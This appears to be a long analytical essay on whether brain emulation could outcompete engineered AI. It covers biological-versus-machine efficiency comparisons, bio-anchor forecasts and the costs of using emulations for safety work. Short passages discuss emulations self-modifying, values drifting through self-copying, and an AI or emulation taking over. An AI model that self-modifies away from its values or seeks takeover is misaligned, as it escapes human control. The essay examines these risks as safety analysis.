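Chess is a clear case of a machine doing a human task differently from the way people do it. IBM estimated that Garry Kasparov could examine about three positions a second, while Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, examined 200 million.

The method didn't carry over to Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and searched far less. The same approach then worked in chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reported that AlphaZero beat the leading conventional program while examining 60,000 positions a second, compared with the other program's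 60 million. That is much closer to how people play, though AlphaZero still examined 20,000 times as many positions a second as Kasparov.

No one has emulated a grandmaster's brain, so the engineered machines worked sooner by default, and their building cost can't be compared with an emulation's. The machines needed more practice than people do. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played five million.

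DeepMind's *AlphaGo Zero: Starting from scratch* (2017) rated the hardware for the 2015 version of AlphaGo at about 40 kilowatts and the hardware for AlphaGo Zero, two years later, at about 1 kilowatt. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the hardware's rated power fell from about 2,000 times the brain's to about 50 times.

### Kidneys and insulin

Willem Kolff built the first practical dialysis machine in 1943. It passes blood along a membrane, and waste diffuses through into a fluid on the other side. A kidney instead filters out most of what is dissolved in the blood and then takes back what the body needs, using about a million tiny tubes. More than 80 years later, no one has built a usable artificial kidney that copies this process.

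Christiano estimated how much power a dialysis machine uses. A machine that draws two to three kilowatts for ten hours a week averages 120 to 180 watts. He guessed that the kidneys use half a watt, based on their share of the body's mass, which would mean the machine uses about 300 times as much power. But kidneys use more energy than their mass suggests. Physiologists attribute 7 to 10 per cent of the body's resting energy use to them, or 6 to 8 watts, so the machine uses 15 to 30 times as much.

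By his estimate, the machine compared far worse on the cost of building it. A dialysis machine costs $15,000 and serves 15 patients, so each patient's share would buy 20,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while the tissue in a kidney contains about 0.2. That is a factor of 100,000, which he cut to 10,000 because he thought the dialysis industry inefficient. But these figures compare the machine with a kidney that a body grows for itself, which patients can't buy. The nearest alternative is a transplant, which usually works better than dialysis, costs less over several years, and doesn't require surgeons to know how to design a kidney.

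Insulin is a better example of copying. In the 1960s chemists assembled the molecule step by step in the laboratory, but the process was too laborious to supply patients. In 1978 a team working with the company Genentech put the genetic instructions for human insulin into bacteria, which then made it at lower cost, and the product went on sale in 1982. However, the instructions for insulin are very short and biologists already had cells that could use them, while the builders of an emulation have neither advantage.

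### Christiano's comparisons

Dialysis was one example in a longer list. Christiano thought human-made devices were typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts in energy or mass, with a further factor of 100 to 10,000 in manufacturing cost. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent.

| Device | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
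| Solar panel | Time to repay its own cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy to run | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Robot movement | Energy to run | 100 times worse |
| Light detector | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |

The rows don't look very consistent, and a solar panel falls near one end of the range or the other depending on the measure. The manufacturing figures also convert prices to energy at five cents a kilowatt-hour, which counts wages and profits as energy. Christiano acknowledged that this might make evolution look better by a factor of ten.

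According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Cotra used such comparisons to estimate that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says she combined them with comparisons between AI systems and animals, such as a StarCraft program and a honeybee, and settled on the tenfold penalty in her figure for a transformative model. Because a larger model also needs more training examples, the penalty raises training compute 63-fold. This delays the forecast by a little over three years at the growth rate she and Davidson expected, or by less than two at the measured rate. According to Epoch AI, Cotra also raised the lifetime anchor partly because built things are generally inefficient.

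David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in the open thread, objects that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. The comparisons with kidneys and leaves would have given much the same result 20 years earlier or later. Chips are an exception. By Christiano's figures, a V100 does about 6,700 times as many FLOP per joule as a Celeron processor from 2000. But that measures progress in hardware, and Cotra needed to know how well learning algorithms use a FLOP. Astral Codex Ten makes a related point about solar power, which a few decades ago was several orders of magnitude worse than photosynthesis, so the size of the gap depends on the year it is measured.

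Christiano assumed 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain when he compared it with the chip, so using the comparison to estimate the brain's computing power is also partly circular. If he had assumed 10^18 FLOP/s, the same chip would look 1,000 times worse.

These ratios compare machines with organisms. They don't compare AI with emulation, because an emulation is also a machine. It would copy the brain's wiring but not its 20-watt power consumption. The event-driven emulation needs about 34,000 H100s to store its synapses, and at 700 watts each they would draw 24 megawatts, more than a million times what a brain uses.

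### What neural networks owe to neuroscience

Neural networks are the most important case for the view that copying biology works, since the technology behind current AI is named after the brain. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the view. Kunihiko Fukushima copied the way these cells are arranged in a 1980 image-recognition network, which led to the convolutional networks that AlphaGo used.

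Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that neuroscience had repeatedly helped AI in this way and would continue to. Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, examined such claims in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) and concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

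Reinforcement learning shows why the two accounts are hard to separate. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method of learning from errors in predicted reward, drawing on psychologists' studies of how animals learn. In the 1990s neuroscientists used their algorithm to explain recordings from cells that release dopamine.

Engineers also dropped features of biology that got in their way. A convolutional network can apply the same nine weights at every point of an image 224 pixels square, while using separate weights at each point would take about 450,000. A brain can't reuse weights this way, because each synapse has its own strength. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight contributed to an error, has no confirmed counterpart in the brain.

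Gershman's account seems closer to the evidence for recent systems, but the dispute matters less here than it might appear. Even on the account more generous to neuroscience, AI researchers borrowed a layout or a learning principle without copying the ion channels. Such borrowing gives them a reason to read neuroscience, but it doesn't suggest that emulating a brain would take little computing power.

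### Hanson's porting argument

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), gives a different reason to expect copying to win. He compares emulation to moving old software to a new computer. If a company depends on a program that nobody there understands any more, its engineers would have to work out everything the program does before they could rewrite it. They could instead write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program unchanged. This is often cheaper because the engineers need to understand only the old machine, and a longer program doesn't need a longer emulator.

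In the analogy, neurons are the old machine and the mind is the program. Rewriting the program looked very slow. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Flight and dialysis don't answer this argument, because wings and kidneys do fairly simple jobs that engineers could describe. The mind may be more like the old program. But porting a program is easy partly because somebody designed the old machine and wrote a manual for it, and because its disk can be read without destroying it. Neither is true of the brain, since no one has a manual for a synapse and scanning a brain for emulation destroys it.

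Progress in AI during 2025 and 2026 makes it difficult to believe the other half of the comparison, that centuries of work remain, even though AI agents still need help with many longer tasks. At the rate Hanson's researchers described, a field would have moved 2.5 to 5 percentage points closer to human ability in the ten years after his book. In 14 months of that decade, AI systems went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them, though a set of problems isn't a whole field.

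The analogy also left out another way of replacing the old program, which is to train a network on what people have written until its output is good enough. Developers do this without copying the mind or understanding it well enough to rewrite it. So Hanson was right that nobody would learn how the mind's software works in time to rewrite it by hand, but wrong to think this favoured emulation.

His argument still holds when the customer wants a copy of a particular person's mind. Training a model on someone's emails can't recover that person's memories, as the earlier diary example shows. For general work, a brain emulation now has to compete with AI systems that are already on sale.

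### How much the analogy adds to direct evidence

In 2008, and even in 2020, forecasters had little except analogies to go on. They can now see which approach succeeded first for many kinds of work, which is more informative than any historical case. They can also calculate how much computing power published AI models need to run.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the analogy loses influence. If two independent estimates of the same quantity have uncertainties a and d, in orders of magnitude, the best weighted average gives the first a weight of

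(1/a²) / (1/a² + 1/d²)

Cotra's comparisons had an uncertainty of about one order of magnitude. If direct evidence establishes the computing power needed to run a model to within a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, the biological analogy gets about 8 per cent of the weight. Even this is generous, because it assumes that kidneys and leaves are relevant.

The error in Cotra's forecast supports the same conclusion, because it came mainly from the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers can measure from AI itself. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that this rate seems to vary about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that her main source had measured an easy one. Over ten years, the difference between her assumed rate and the measured one compounds to a factor of about 4,000, compared with a factor of 63 for the penalty she took from biology.

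Direct evidence is much thinner for abilities that AI systems still lack. If nobody can say within a factor of ten how much computing power those abilities will need, the formula gives the analogy half the weight, provided the analogy is no more uncertain. But the historical cases don't all favour the engineers on missing abilities, because engineers often succeeded sooner by leaving out part of what the organism does, and in some cases they never added it. Aircraft still can't gather their own fuel as birds gather food. Dialysis doesn't replace the hormones that kidneys make, so patients often need them as drugs.

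## What the extra computation means for plans to build emulations first

Some researchers want people to build human emulations before other advanced AI, or instead of it, because a faithful copy of a person would start with that person's values. Developers of other AI systems have to specify values or train them in, and nobody knows how to do either reliably. But an emulation needs so much more hardware than a language model that developers may be unwilling to wait for one, or to use it once it exists.

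### What advocates would do with an emulation

According to the 2026 memo on emulation and AI, the most common proposal is to copy people whom others already trust and have the copies do safety research. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side is four years ahead. If its emulations thought a thousand times as fast as people, they would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) suggests copying people who are especially intelligent and ethical. He thinks the copies would be easier to screen than other AI, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in humans.

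A more ambitious plan is to improve an emulation step by step until it is more capable than any person, in the hope that its values survive. Salamon favours emulation on balance, but she compares the brain to "spaghetti code" and warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. A commenter in the forum discussion *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* objects that an emulation could modify itself until it thought substantially differently from a human. Eth expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be, but they could avoid only the changes whose effects they foresaw.

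An emulation could also serve as a reference for human values. Other AI systems would learn by observing it or by having it rate their behaviour, and Eth points out that fast emulations could supply more feedback than people can. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) summarises a talk in which Maria Avramidou argued that a successful emulation would remove the need to specify values at the start, but that the values could still drift, depending on the environment. For example, if emulations eager to copy themselves became more common, their values would spread too.

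### Bostrom's doubts about the order

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered whether emulation should come first and, according to Eth, leaned towards starting with AI designed from scratch, because such AI would eventually be more powerful than any emulation. If emulations came first, humanity would face one dangerous transition when they arrived and another when AI overtook them.

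Let a be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in disaster, b the chance of disaster if people build advanced AI without them, and c the chance if emulations help to build it. Starting with emulations is safer if

(1 − a)(1 − c) > 1 − b

If b is 20 per cent and a is 5 per cent, for example, c has to be below about 16 per cent.

Eth thinks starting with emulations would be safer because an emulation as clever as a person couldn't easily take over a world of billions of people, and because the brain's messy design would slow down attempts to improve it. He expects c to be low partly because emulations would think so fast, and quotes Hanson's estimate of about 1,000 times human speed. According to the memo, current connections between chips would limit emulations to about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give the emulations the equivalent of 20 years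 to work on safety, instead of the 4,000 they would have at Hanson's speed. The hardware demands therefore weaken the safety argument even for a government that doesn't care about the price.

Salamon also expected emulations to speed up as computers did, so AI programs would stop getting faster relative to the emulations studying them. That seems unlikely now, because the arithmetic AI systems depend on is improving much faster than the connections that limit an emulation.

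Bostrom also worried that brain research would lead first to neuromorphic AI, which would borrow parts of the brain's design without copying anyone's brain. In a 2014 article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that work on emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a distorted copy of a person. Eth explains that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous route because it would be too messy to align easily and would lack the compassion built into a human brain.

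How much this matters depends on which technology is likely to arrive first. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent if emulations come first, 20 per cent if AI designed from scratch does and 40 per cent if neuromorphic AI does. Compared with AI designed from scratch, trying to build emulations then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if it succeeds and raises it by 20 if it produces neuromorphic AI instead. The attempt is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to produce neuromorphic AI.

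*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that AI developers could exploit any partial knowledge of the brain that brought emulation much closer. The memo considers this danger small, crediting neuroscience with about 3 per cent of AI progress and estimating that $100 million is about 7 per cent of annual world spending on relevant neuroscience. On those figures, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Both inputs are guesses, and an average is a poor guide to the effect of a single decisive discovery.

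### Recent advocates

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of about thirty researchers, presents emulation as a way to create software that has human values because it is based on human brains. It says the strategy can work only if advanced AI doesn't arrive very soon and a concerted effort can speed up emulation considerably without creating other serious risks. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome told the meeting that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years. Rao reports that at the following year's workshop, a group planning a new roadmap described emulations as potentially "aligned by default".

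Other advocates have plans that don't require a finished emulation. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, which develops methods for mapping brains, told the 2024 workshop that wiring diagrams could help safety researchers by showing how neural circuits encode social instincts and control learning. He thought useful results were possible within a decade. This plan doesn't require the computing power to run an emulation, but what researchers learn could also help someone build neuromorphic AI.

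In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) is more concerned with progress than with safety. He argues that if AI falls short of human ability even when computing clusters cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, developers will need new ideas, which may have to come from the brain.

The start-up Eon Systems gives its aim in the title of *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human brain. Schons also began his research mainly hoping to make AI safer, but AI is developing so quickly that he has become less sure emulation would do so.

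### The price of an hour's work

Safety overhead, also commonly called the alignment tax, is the extra burden of building a system in a safer way rather than the least demanding way. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts money, developers' time, computation and lost performance.

The memo estimates the running cost of an emulation from the 20,000 H100s it thinks are needed to hold one in memory. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $40,000 an hour. If the emulation thinks s times as fast as a person, an hour of a person's work costs

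$40,000 / s

With s between one and five, the cost is $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that the memo assumes for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of chips and the speed. The first three rows use the memo's range of chip counts, and the last combines the memo's central count with the speed Lu and colleagues measured in their simulation of 86 billion neurons.

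| Chips | Speed compared with a person | Cost per person-hour | Multiple of $200 | AI copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 to 5 times | $4,000 to $20,000 | 20 to 100 | 625 to 1,250 |
| 20,000 | 1 to 5 times | $8,000 to $40,000 | 40 to 200 | 1,250 to 2,500 |
| 40,000 | 1 to 5 times | $16,000 to $80,000 | 80 to 400 | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 1/65 | $2.6 million | 13,000 | 1,250 to 2,500 |

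The 20,000-chip figure assumes pruning. An emulation that keeps all its synapses and can learn needs about 40,000 chips, which doubles the cost if the speed stays the same. The extra chips would allow a somewhat higher top speed, since each would have half as many neurons to update. If communication between chips took as long as before, the top speed would rise from five times human speed to about seven, and the lowest cost per person-hour would be about $11,600 instead of $16,000.

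Speed is the least certain input. Lu and colleagues used older chips and software that others could improve, but their neurons were also much simpler than those in the memo. Nobody has yet run a simulation of that size in real time, let alone five times faster.

The calculation also assumes that the emulation works around the clock. If it slept eight hours a day, each working hour would require 50% more computation. Salamon suggests avoiding the need for sleep by saving a copy at a moment of peak productivity and restarting from it whenever the emulation tires, but the emulation would then forget everything it had done since the copy was saved.

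### Competing for ordinary work

An emulation running at one to five times human speed does the work of one to five people. By the memo's figures, an employer would choose it over AI only if one person's work were worth more than the work of 250 to 2,500 AI copies. Even if future models needed 100 chips per copy, the employer could have 40 to 200 copies for the same money.

The gap is wider when measured by price per completed task. In the tests described earlier, Mistral Large 4 cost about $2 per task at its high reasoning setting. An emulation that took an hour to do the same task would cost 4,000 to 20,000 times as much.

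Running more copies of an AI model doesn't help if the model can't do the work. In that case, the cheapest alternative to an emulation is an ordinary person, and the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much. An emulation would therefore be more expensive than the alternative for nearly any work that either AI or a person could do, even if the memo's inputs contain large errors.

Some buyers might still want an emulation. A government could need the same trusted official in several places at once, or a month of one person's thinking in six days. These uses could create a small market for emulations, but they wouldn't give other developers a reason to stop building AI.

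Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that emulation had to meet an "economic parity challenge", meaning that its total cost, including scanning, must not exceed that of human-level AI. This test is reasonable for a business but too strict for a government that would pay extra for safety, as long as rivals couldn't overtake it with cheaper AI in the meantime.

### Reducing the overhead

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes Christiano's distinction between reducing the overhead and getting people to accept it. Cheaper hardware would slowly reduce the price of an emulation. If rental prices halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed for computing in general, the cost per person-hour would fall to $200 after 13 to 19 years. AI would become cheaper over the same period, so the emulation would be no closer to beating it on price.

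Specialised chips with more memory and less arithmetic could reduce the ratio itself. If a chip designed for emulation cut the cost tenfold, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $800 to $4,000. That would still be 4 to 20 times the professional's rate and 25 to 250 times the cost of running one AI copy for an hour.

Distillation might save more computation. Engineers would run the full emulation and train a smaller network to imitate it. According to the memo, the low functional estimate suggests that a much smaller network could be enough. The memo offers a guess that engineers could capture a person's responses over a few seconds with a moderate amount of computation, but it expresses much less confidence that they could capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years.

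Long-term behaviour is expensive to record. At five times human speed, ten years of a person's life would take two years to run and cost about $700 million. Running many copies at once would produce many short histories instead of one long one. If the copies are conscious, generating the data would also mean putting people through years of experience to train a network.

The data might also be scarce. A person who wrote one token a second without stopping would produce about 32 million tokens a year, whereas developers train language models on trillions. Engineers could get far more data by recording every simulated neuron, or start from a language model and adjust it to resemble the person. Rao describes a related proposal by Patrick Mineault, who would train networks directly on recordings from real brains. He estimated that a million hours of such recordings would correspond to about a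 trillion tokens, and thought there might already be nearly enough.

Distillation also undermines the main reason for trusting an emulation. The smaller network would match the person's behaviour in the situations its training covered, but it wouldn't necessarily reach its decisions the way the person does. Its builders would have to test whether it had learned the right values, as other AI developers do.

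### Paying for a few copies

If a few trusted emulations could oversee a much larger number of AI systems, their cost might be acceptable. Running ten emulations for a year would cost about $3.5 billion at 20,000 chips per emulation, or $7 billion at 40,000. According to the memo, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so the industry or a government could afford this.

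At five times human speed, those ten emulations would do as much work as about 220 full-time staff, who would cost $88 million a year at $200 an hour. To justify the difference in cost, the emulations would need to be more trustworthy than the staff, or able to react when people would be too slow. According to the memo, they would probably not be more trustworthy even than AI, since developers can inspect and test AI systems thoroughly, and an emulated person would live in circumstances no human has experienced.

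Using emulations as a reference for human values needs the least computation. Running an emulation of one person for a thousand hours would cost $40 million, and doing the same for ten people would cost $400 million. But scanning the ten brains could cost up to $40 billion at the memo's estimate of $4 billion per scan, though reusing the microscopes would reduce this. Researchers can already interview living people for far less, and language models have learned a good deal about human values from text.

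### What a pause would change

The memo finds a plausible role for emulations only if governments enforce a worldwide pause on developing more advanced AI. Without a pause, every developer would have to give up better and cheaper systems voluntarily. A pause could remove the cheapest alternative to emulation, but people could still do safety research at a fortieth to a two-hundredth of the cost of emulation. Advocates would have to show that emulated researchers could achieve something in the available time that a much larger group of people could not.

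Enforcement would be awkward because emulations and AI models can use the same chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at full rated speed could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten months. Inspectors would therefore need to check what the emulation's computers were running. They would also have to stop anyone from using the brain research to build neuromorphic AI.

The pause would have to last long enough, too. The memo assumes that building an emulation would take 12 months once human-level AI was available to help. If a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the probability that it lasts T months is

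e^(−hT)

If h is one in twelve, the pause has a 37 per cent chance of lasting the 12 months. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research today would save about 0.3 months of that time. Even with the most favourable value of h, this would raise the chance of finishing before the pause collapsed by less than one percentage point.

The 12-month figure depends on very capable AI doing much of the research. A pause that began before such AI existed might have to last for decades. For it to have an even chance of lasting 20 years, its risk of collapse would have to stay below about 3.5 per cent a year. Salamon raises the possibility that a partially controlled AI could build the emulations, but people would then have to trust that AI before they had the emulations meant to make AI safe.

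### Timing if computation were free

An approach can be affordable and still be ready too late. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* treats cost, performance and date as separate tests, and notes that high cost is a minor problem if the first project to build a sufficiently powerful system can attract the money it needs.

Emulations seem likely to arrive too late for these plans. Schons thinks the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten the timeline by much, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the chemistry of handling tissue.

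The memo is more optimistic about AI's help, but still expects the work to take at least six months after superintelligent AI arrives, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on a mouse before scanning a person. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers. Free computation would help only where simulations could replace experiments.

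The first emulation may not be a copy of a particular person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic model without any one person's memories and personality. It might show how human brains work in general, but people could not base their trust in it on knowing the original person.

Even if the builders copied a known person, they would have to check that the copy was accurate. Eth thinks minor mistakes would be tolerable because the brain copes well with small disturbances. But the memo warns that a flawed copy might behave like someone drunk or insane. Some errors might become apparent only after years of simulated life. At five times human speed, a test lasting ten simulated years would take two real years, during which other developers could continue to improve their AI.

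It could also help the strategy if AI progress stalled for decades, as Koene thinks possible, or if a pause lasted that long. Researchers might then finish scanning and testing an emulation before other AI could replace people. A government that wanted an emulation could then run it for about $350 million a year, even at the current prices used in the memo.
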